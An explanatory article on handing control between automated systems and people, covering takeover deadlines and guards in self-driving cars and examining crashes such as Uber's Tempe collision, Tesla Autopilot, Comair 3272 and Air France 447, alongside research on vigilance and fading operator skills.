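# Handing control back from machine to human: why a takeover deadline needs a guard

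## What happens when control passes between a machine and a person?

A handoff is the transfer of control between a person and an automated system, in either direction. Pilots hand the aircraft to an autopilot soon after take-off and usually take it back before landing, and drivers now do something similar with cars that steer and brake for themselves on certain roads. Most handoffs are uneventful because the person chose when to make them. Problems tend to arise when the automation meets conditions its designers did not build it for, and someone has to resume control within seconds. A handoff from the automated system back to manual control is called a *reversion*. Many systems put a time limit on reversions, and much depends on what the machine does if the person has not responded when time runs out.

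### A car approaching roadworks

In this example, a car is driving itself along a motorway at a steady 120 km/h while its driver reads messages on a phone. A works crew has closed the lane ahead. The times in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the order of events follows the sequence in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers.

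| Seconds from the request | Distance to the roadworks | Event | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 633 m | The car's cameras detect the closure, which lies outside the system's limits | Automation |
| 0 | 600 m | A chime and a dashboard message tell the driver to take over | Automation |
| 1.5 | 550 m | The driver looks up from the phone | Automation |
| 3 | 500 m | The driver grasps the wheel | Automation |
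| 5 | 433 m | The driver turns the wheel to begin a lane change | Driver |
| 9 | 300 m | The car runs steadily in the open lane | Driver |
| 10 | 267 m | The time allowed for a response ends | Driver |
| 18 | 0 m | The car passes the start of the roadworks | Driver |

The chime is the *takeover request*, the machine's signal that a person should resume control (UN vehicle regulators call it a transition demand). Two periods start at the request. The *time budget* is the time until the car reaches the hazard or the system's limit. Here it is 18 seconds, the time the car takes to cover 600 metres at 120 km/h. The *reversion window* is the time the driver has to respond, which the designers of this imaginary car set to ten seconds in the software. The *deadline* is the moment the window closes.

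The gap between the two clocks is all the time and distance the car has to do something else if the driver never responds. In this case, it is eight seconds and 267 metres. Some designs leave no gap because they set the two clocks equal.

*Takeover time* runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input, here five seconds. Researchers have measured it in different ways. Liang and colleagues describe two readings of the phrase "the start of manual driving" in the relevant international standard. Some experimenters stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, or when the driver presses a button to activate manual driving. Others wait for the first conscious steering or braking, usually defined as a wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 per cent of its travel. For the driver at the roadworks, the first method gives three seconds and the second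 gives five.

Liang and colleagues prefer the later mark, partly because the time people need to get their hands on the wheel hardly varies between scenarios. This may be because grabbing the wheel is closer to a reflex than to a decision. A driver can do it at once without knowing why the car is chiming. Such a driver is *out of the loop*, meaning they have not been controlling or following the process and so lack a current picture of it.

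The *takeover buffer* is the time budget minus the takeover time, which in this case is 13 seconds. Changing lane and steadying the car takes four of those seconds, leaving nine before the cones. A slow driver can have no buffer at all. Average takeover times in published studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a driver at the top of that range would reach the roadworks before taking control of the car.

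### Who starts the transfer

The machine started this handover. The driver could have started it instead by noticing the warning signs and braking before any chime. The difference matters because we learn nothing about the person from the machine's request, whereas a person who reaches for the controls unprompted has shown that they are awake and have noticed something, though their judgement may still be poor.

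*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) tested both arrangements in a laboratory. Participants (seventeen undergraduates in the first of two experiments) kept the water in two fictional reservoirs between set levels while watching a row of gauges and resetting a coloured bar. A computer could take over the gauges. In some conditions the participant decided when to switch control. In others the computer took over the gauges automatically when the participant's performance fell below a threshold, and in some of those it also returned them to manual control.

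Montgomery counted mode errors, in which a participant accidentally responded to the gauges while the computer was already handling them. Mode errors made up a larger share of responses when the computer did the switching, particularly when it switched in both directions. In the second experiment, Montgomery changed the two-way arrangement so that the computer signalled the participant to make the switch, instead of only announcing that a switch had happened. The proportion of mode errors then fell below the level found when the computer made only the switch to automation.

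The second experiment supports a modest point about design, which is that people keep better track of who is in control when the change requires an action of their own. It does not rule out letting machines start handoffs. The best overall performance in the first experiment came when the computer took over the gauges if the participant was struggling and the participant chose when to take them back, although the gain depended on leaving the gauges automated for much of the time. A student misreading the state of a gauge display is also in a very different situation from a driver at motorway speed.

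### What silence means

Now suppose the driver approaching the roadworks has fallen asleep. Ten seconds after the chime sounds, the car is 267 metres from the cones. What happens next depends on how the designers had already programmed the software to act when a driver doesn't respond.

The designers may have written the software to switch off at the deadline. This is an *unguarded deadline*, when the machine gives up control whether or not anyone is ready to take over. If no one is ready, nobody is steering or braking, and the car rolls on towards the works crew, slowed only by drag.

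The designers may instead have attached a *guard*, which is a condition that must be true before control can change, for example that the driver is attentive and holding the wheel. If the condition is false when the deadline arrives, the automation keeps control and carries out the *safe default*. For an automated car this is normally a controlled stop, known as a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. Stopping from 120 km/h in 267 metres takes steady braking of about 2.1 metres per second squared, which is unremarkable. If the designers had set the window at 16 seconds, only 67 metres would remain and the car would need to brake at 8.3 metres per second squared, close to the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road. Even a controlled stop is only relatively safe, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind.

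The term "guard" comes from the theory of timed automata, a branch of computer science that models a system as a set of states with running clocks. A guard is the condition that must hold before the system can change state. The term is not standard in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers more often write about a driver's readiness or receptivity. It is useful here because it refers to something an engineer has to build, whereas readiness is a property the driver may or may not have.

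A third possible meaning of silence is that the automation carries on as before. That is fine when the handoff is optional, as when a car offers manual control on an open road and the driver ignores the offer. At the roadworks, carrying on only postpones the problem by eight seconds.

The idea of attaching a consequence to silence is old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and developed a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts while ignoring the person. At level 6, in the usual wording, the computer allows the human a restricted time to veto an action before carrying it out, so silence counts as consent.

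The phrase "a restricted time" is a later condensation. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, returned to the original three-page table, in which the computer at level 6 "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The original wording is stricter, because any time limit, however short, is "a restricted time", but whether someone has "plenty of time" depends on the person and the circumstances. Johnson and colleagues also point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table for a single decision step, and that later researchers applied it to whole activities.

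A veto window can work well. In his lecture slides *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?"), 稲垣 (2018), Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba gives the example of an aircraft system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew and starts a countdown. Unless the crew veto it before the countdown ends, the aircraft makes an emergency descent. This default makes sense because pilots short of oxygen may be unable to respond, and the descent brings them to thicker air. The same rule has the opposite effect in a takeover request, because the machine is proposing to withdraw, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car loses its only controller.

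稲垣 sets out four ways of wording the request and follows each to its end:

- "Take over within *T* seconds." If the driver does nothing, the system disengages after *T* seconds and the car is uncontrolled.
- "Take over; the system will disengage once it has confirmed that you are driving." If the driver does nothing, the system keeps control and works towards a state of minimal risk.
- "Take over within *T* seconds, or refuse." A refusal keeps the system in control, but silence still ends with an uncontrolled car.
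- "Take over immediately; the system is disengaging now." The car is uncontrolled almost at once unless the driver is very quick.

He ranks the confirm-first request best, then the request with a right of refusal, then the plain time limit, and immediate disengagement last. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the value of a successful takeover, *b* the value of the automation bringing the car to a safe state, and *c* the harm from a car that nobody controls. The plain time limit is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Waiting for confirmation is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*) more. That margin is positive whenever some drivers fail to take over in time and an automated stop is better than no control. If a fraction *v* of drivers would use a right of refusal, offering it recovers *v*(*b* + *c*) of the margin.

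The calculation was not tested with drivers, and its result depends on its assumptions. It gives *p* the same value under the plain and the confirm-first request, but a driver who knows that the car will stop by itself might respond more slowly. If *p* fell by *d* for that reason, the confirm-first design would lose *d*(*a* − *b*) of its advantage. The loss would have to be large to reverse the ranking, because *c* stands for an uncontrolled car at speed. The value of *b* is a more problematic assumption, because an automated stop has value only if the automation can still perform one, and a car that has just lost its main sensors may not be able to.

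### Who has to be watching

The level of automation determines whether a driver may read messages at all. The usual scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Only three levels matter for handoffs.

At level 2 the car controls both speed and steering, and the driver has to supervise it continuously. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that safety depends on the driver being able to intervene effectively, and that drivers who overestimate the automation stop paying attention. The car may not request a takeover, because noticing the problem is the driver's job. At level 3 the automation watches the road, and the driver may attend to something else but must respond to a takeover request. At level 4 the automation also deals with its own limits and failures, without counting on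 anyone to respond.

The car at the roadworks is therefore a level 3 car. The deadline problem is most acute at this level because the driver is free to stop watching but is still the backup. According to 稲垣, the basic model of level 3 in the 2016 edition of J3016 had the system disengage "an appropriate time" after the request, which is the plain time limit from his list. The 2014 edition included a level at which the system kept control if the driver failed to respond. In 2016 the corresponding level was changed so that the system needs no help from the user, which left no obvious place on the scale for a car that requests a takeover and then stops if nobody responds. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 among the main changes in that year's edition.

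### How pilots do it

Two pilots sharing a cockpit have a similar problem, which they solved with a short script. According to *Who Is Flying the Plane?* in Flying magazine, the US Federal Aviation Administration's reason for the script is that accidents and incidents have happened because pilots misunderstood who had control. Both pilots may try to fly the aircraft, or neither may be flying it.

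*Positive exchange of controls*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a three-line exchange. An instructor who wants to fly says "I have the controls", the student replies "You have the controls", and the instructor repeats "I have the controls". A US Navy flight manual, under the heading *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, lets either pilot begin the exchange but requires all three parts and the word "controls", so that crew members who have never met use the same form. A pilot explains in AOPA's *You have the flight controls* that the exchange is meant to ensure that someone is flying the aircraft and that both pilots know who is flying and who is not.

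The acknowledgement is a guard, in the terms used for the car. Control passes only when the other pilot confirms it, and without a reply the pilot who is flying continues to fly. The guard is imperfect because a pilot can confirm without having looked at the airspeed. But a confirmation shows that the other pilot is conscious, has heard, and accepts the job, which is more than an unguarded deadline shows about a driver.

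Pilots can usually repeat themselves until they get an answer, but the car has only 600 metres in which to get one. It needs the pilots' rule that nobody lets go of the controls until somebody else has hold of them, and it also needs something to do if the road is running out and nobody has replied. The question for any machine that returns control on a timer is therefore what must be true at the deadline for the transfer to be safe.

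## How have handoffs failed when nobody was ready?

In each of the four cases below, two on roads and two in the air, a machine gave up control, or left an emergency to a person, without checking that the person was ready. One machine waited one second for its operator, and the others allowed no fixed time, unlike the ten-second countdown at the imaginary roadworks.

### Tempe, 2018: a wait without a warning

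On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB had the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

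| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the system labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the system predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label becomes "bicycle"; still no predicted conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other"; the system plans to steer around the object | Looking down |
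| 1.2 | 43.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", now directly ahead; steering will no longer work, and the system holds back its braking | Looking down |
| about 1 | about 43 | The hold continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator's steering disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

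The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected the woman with more than five seconds to spare. But whenever it relabelled an object, it discarded the record of how that object had been moving, so each time it relabelled her, it treated her as a new object with no known direction. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the system never labelled her a pedestrian.

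Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber added the hold because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have softened the impact.

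The hold was a one-second reversion window that opened without a takeover request, and the operator had no way of knowing about it. When it began, she was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking in that direction. Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. Even if an alert had sounded at the start of the hold, a three-second response would have been much too slow.

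The NTSB's speeds allow a rough calculation of how much the lost second mattered. When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached that level instantly. Under the system's own limit on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been between 30 and 35 mph. The four seconds before the hold mattered more, when the system was tracking the woman but failing to predict where she was going.

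The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before. Without help from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and the standard car either missed it or slowed sharply before hitting it.

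The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes. Uber afterwards phased out the hold, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and left the Volvo systems switched on.

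### Teslas and emergency vehicles: less than a second

In August 2021 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles that had stopped to deal with earlier collisions. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses sixteen crashes at such scenes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A collision warning sounded immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On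 average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact, a time in which a car at 110 km/h travels at most about 30 metres.

All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, the sign of engagement that the car monitored, but did not react to a parked vehicle with its crew at work. Nine of the eleven cars gave no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the collision, and four of those gave none at all during the final stretch on Autopilot. NHTSA inferred that the drivers may have been complying with the monitoring system as Tesla designed it.

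The late aborts probably changed the outcome of few of these crashes, because by that point hardly any driver could have done much. NHTSA did not explain what triggered the aborts. The chance to avoid the collision came in the seven or so seconds before, when Autopilot was still driving towards the scene and the driver was letting it.

NHTSA also looked beyond emergency scenes and examined 191 crashes closely. It set aside 85 because outside factors explained them or there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the primary factor was that the driver failed to intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions the owner's manual warned about, such as rain or roads with cross traffic.

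By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and observed a trend of avoidable ones, involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. In its closing document, it attributed these crashes to a mismatch between Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged and its permissive automation, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

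Tesla recalled 2.03 million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that all but about 24,000 had received the remedy by January 2026. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy is good enough.

### Comair 3272: ice and an autopilot

Comair flight 3272 left Covington, Kentucky, for Detroit at about 15:08 on 9 January 1997 and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, at about 15:54, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain, Comair Flight 3272*. All 29 people aboard died. The aircraft was an Embraer EMB-120 Brasilia, a twin-engined turboprop.

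As the aircraft descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet, a thin, rough layer of ice probably built up on the leading edges of its surfaces. The NTSB thought the pilots might have been unable to perceive it. Ice reduces a wing's lift and adds drag. A pilot flying by hand would notice this as a growing need to pull back or hold the controls to one side. An autopilot makes those corrections itself, so the aircraft can hold its assigned altitude and heading while its margin above a stall (the point at which the wing loses much of its lift) shrinks. The NTSB thought the crew might not have noticed the performance deteriorating because they had the autopilot on through several descents, turns, power changes and speed reductions.

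An aircraft was in a left turn at 4,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled until it was nearly upside down and descended rapidly to the ground (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999). The disconnection may have been the pilots' first unmistakable sign that something was wrong, and by then the aircraft was already going out of control.

The NTSB (1998) said little about the handoff in its official finding. It put the probable cause largely on the Federal Aviation Administration, including the agency's failure to require adequate minimum airspeeds for icing conditions. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Embraer EMB-120RT Brasilia N265CA, Thursday 9 January 1997* records the contributing factors as the crew's decision to fly in icing near the lower limit of the speed range with the flaps retracted, and Comair's failure to give its pilots clear minimum speeds. If the plane had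 been flying 20 or 30 knots faster, the same disconnection might have been only a nuisance.

The FAA later changed the handoff on a different aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2. In 2000, it ordered operators to install a system that disconnects the autopilot before the aircraft stalls, according to *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009), by the aviation news outlet AIN. The system was meant to stop the autopilot from trimming the nose higher and higher to compensate for lost lift, and to give pilots control while they could still prevent a stall. AIN asked why the FAA considered this important for the MU-2 but not for other types such as the Brasilia.

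### Air France 447: control without a picture

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Brazil crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest and two copilots were at the controls when ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed.

The airspeed readings on Air France 447 disagreed for a time. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that, according to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), this disagreement led the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The autopilot could not fly the plane without a reliable airspeed.

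The BEA treats the autopilot disconnection and the stall warning as the flight's two turning points. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots' inputs took the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly safely, less than one minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain had not yet returned to the cockpit.

The copilots were awake, qualified and at the controls, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the crew may have believed the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the shaking of a stalled aircraft for a sign of flying too fast. They took no recovery action, and the aircraft stayed in the stall until it hit the sea. The BEA lists both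 the loss of consistent airspeed readings and the inappropriate control inputs that followed among the causes.

### Four kinds of failure

The plainest failure is a machine that returns control when it reaches its own limit, as the autopilots on both aircraft did. Inagaki ranked this immediate disengagement last among his four ways of wording a takeover request. Its drawback is that conditions the automation can't handle tend to be hard for a person too. Both crews got back an aircraft that was more difficult to fly than the one they had handed to the autopilot.

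A machine can also wait on a person who does not know that it is waiting. The Uber car did this for one second while a timer ran in its software. The Teslas had no such timer, but the effect was similar, because Autopilot kept driving towards the parked vehicles and the Tesla drivers had no sign until the last moments that they now had to avoid them. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports on a newer NHTSA investigation, prompted by crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which Tesla's self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over. It could end in a recall of 3.2 million cars.

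Air France 447 is the clearest example of someone accepting control without understanding the situation. The Comair pilots may have been in the same position, although they had far less time to work out what was happening. In the machine's data, this failure looks like a success, because a person is responding and making deliberate inputs. Takeover time, as researchers measure it, would also be short.

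A person may also have control without knowing it. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, ran into a house at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. Condon reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. If he was sincere, he had taken control without realising it.

### Were these failures of supervision?

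A good objection to treating the road cases as handoff failures is that the Uber operator and the Tesla drivers were already responsible for watching the road. A level 2 car is not guaranteed to request a takeover, and its driver never gives up that responsibility, so the car has none to hand back. On this view, the crashes happened because the drivers stopped supervising.

There is strong evidence that an attentive person would probably have avoided these crashes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator at Tempe would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The Tesla drivers had eight seconds on average. NHTSA uses "avoidable crashes" to mean crashes that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

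But these designs depended on supervision, and the designers had reason to expect it to fail. Uber's emergency logic gave the operator one second to act and did not check whether she was looking. The company had cameras that could show how its operators behaved but rarely reviewed the video, and it had stopped putting a second person in the car. NHTSA says that, legally, a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the vehicle, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the way the system works. People who have agreed to watch often stop watching, and designers can know this without knowing the psychological reasons.

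The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found the same pattern in cars from another manufacturer. It covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, according to AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a second car hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. Its driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going about 27 mph over the limit through a work zone.

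Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that in both crashes neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away. The NTSB found that the cars' systems for detecting distracted drivers missed glances away from the road. It named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash and linked the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford for integrating its speed management with BlueCruise in a way that permitted excessive speed.

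Ford replied that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is a fair defence against faulty manufacture, but it also means that a working system can drive into a stopped car at highway speed if the driver is not looking. The NTSB asked for better detection of distraction, changes to BlueCruise and stronger federal standards, so it evidently did not think that telling drivers to pay attention was enough.

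So these were failures of supervision, but we still need to decide what the car should do when supervision fails. In simulation, the Volvo from the Tempe crash braked without anyone watching.

### What a guard could have changed

Tempe is the best candidate. A guard on the one-second hold would have checked, before the hold began, whether the operator was looking at the road. She was still looking down at that moment, so the safe default would have been to brake at once. On the rough figures above, this would have softened the impact but probably not prevented it, because the system recognised the danger so late. The Volvo's own braking might have prevented it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a default that can act in time, and adding a guard to Uber's software without one would have achieved much less.

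A guard on the final release of control would have done almost nothing for the Teslas and the Fords. It would have kept the automation in control, which doesn't help if the automation hasn't responded to the obstacle. If Autopilot had stayed on until the driver was ready, it would have controlled the car for the last second and, unless it also braked hard, still hit the fire engine.

These cars needed to check the driver's attention much earlier, during ordinary driving, and slow down gradually if the driver had stopped paying attention. That might have prevented several of the crashes. Checking for hands on the wheel would not have been enough, since all eleven Tesla drivers with detailed data would have passed. Ford's attempt to detect distraction shows that a more ambitious check can also miss the glances that matter.

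By the time Comair's autopilot disconnected, however, keeping it engaged until the pilots were ready would probably have meant letting it fly the aircraft further into the stall. An earlier handoff might have helped, made while the aircraft still had speed to spare and with a warning that the autopilot was working unusually hard. The MU-2 order took roughly that approach. The pilot would take over an aircraft that could still fly, but would still have to react correctly.

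A readiness check alone would not have saved Air France 447. The copilots would have passed any simple test that they were conscious, seated and holding the controls, and an airliner over the Atlantic cannot stop if its pilots fail. The nearest equivalent to a controlled stop is to keep the wings level and hold the nose angle and engine thrust at values known to sustain flight. Pilots' procedures for unreliable airspeed work on this principle. The disagreement between the airspeed readings was temporary, so flying steadily for a short time might have been enough. It is uncertain whether the A330's autopilot could have done this safely, because it would have needed a way to fly without the readings it had just lost.

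## Why are people poorly placed to take over when asked?

People who have agreed to supervise a machine often stop watching it, and those who keep watching may still take over badly. The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. Much of it also applies to the driver in the roadworks example, who has spent the journey reading messages and now has to change lane.

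### The tasks left over

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator gets the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. They usually include checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

Taking over requires skill at the controls and enough knowledge to diagnose a fault. People keep both up by running the process themselves, but the automation now does the routine work. When the operator has to step in, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator who is out of practice is less skilled, and also busier because they have to correct their own mistakes.

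Checking the automation is difficult for a different reason. If the plant's owners installed a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, a person can't verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Operators get almost no practice at taking over if the automation rarely needs help. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

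Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and did not estimate how large these effects are. The argument also depends on designers giving people whatever tasks are left over after automation, which they could choose not to do. But O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, report that in the worst cases designers still automate whatever is feasible and cost-effective and leave the rest to people by default. They add that modern systems often include functions that nobody expected a person to perform. Operators never had any skill at those functions to lose.

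### Watching a machine that rarely fails

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The figure comes from vigilance studies, which test how well people watch for rare signals. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Another traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The eleven Tesla drivers who had their hands on the wheel but did not react seem to have been similarly inattentive.

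*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) measured how often pilots' minds wander. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator at a NASA research centre. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

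With the autopilot on, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time. This fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand using a flight director, a display that showed them which way to steer, and to 7 per cent when they flew by hand without it. The pilots knew they were in an experiment and would be questioned again, so their minds may wander more on an ordinary night flight.

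The evidence from cars is less uniform. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to pool the results of earlier studies, which they describe as mixed. Some found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

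A driver who isn't paying attention misses anything that could have warned them early, such as a sign about the closed lane at the roadworks or a row of brake lights ahead. The driver with the phone therefore starts preparing only when the chime sounds, later than an attentive driver would have.

### An out-of-date picture

When the driver looks up from the phone, they do not immediately know what is going on. They can see the cones, but may not know whether the car that was behind them a minute ago is now in the lane they need.

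Bainbridge writes that operators who run a process by hand keep in mind mainly predictions and decisions they have already worked out, rather than raw readings. For example, they may expect a rising temperature to settle soon. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before they are due to take control, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to act quickly after a takeover request can use only minimal information.

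Automation can also hide the change the person most needs to see. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault holds the readings steady until it can correct no further, as Comair's autopilot did while ice built up on the wings. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor for unusual movements in whatever they control.

Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with a car navigation task, in which participants had help from an expert system (a program that recommends decisions). They varied how much of the work the program did. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes their five levels:

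- The person decides and acts without help.
- The program makes suggestions, but the person decides and acts.
- The program decides and acts if the person agrees.
- The program decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
- The program does everything.

At some point the program failed, and participants had to carry on by hand. Montgomery reports that those who had played at least some part in the decisions before the failure kept relatively high situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Participants with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure.

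So a person can fall out of the loop even while nominally supervising, and a veto arrangement makes this easy because the work continues if they do nothing. The experiment does not show how many seconds a driver would lose, since choosing a route takes longer than steering around a road crew.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time the process allows. Manual shutdown is acceptable if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the process.

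### The skills that fade

An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. Bainbridge warned that operators who spend their time monitoring can become like inexperienced ones, because physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how far and when to move a control. They may then be unable to tell whether the process is swinging because of the original fault or their own handling. An out-of-practice driver at the roadworks might turn the wheel too far and spend the next few seconds correcting it.

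Casner and colleagues found less decay of this kind than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. They counted errors large enough to matter operationally, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot, flight director and automatic engine control all off.

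or so they said in a survey beforehand.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had trained in this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this sort. The serious mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what came next.

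The experimenters also switched off the instrument-failure warnings and introduced faults. When the altimeter on the pilot's side began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not visibly made the comparison.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and so had lost the skill. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people can't show which came first.

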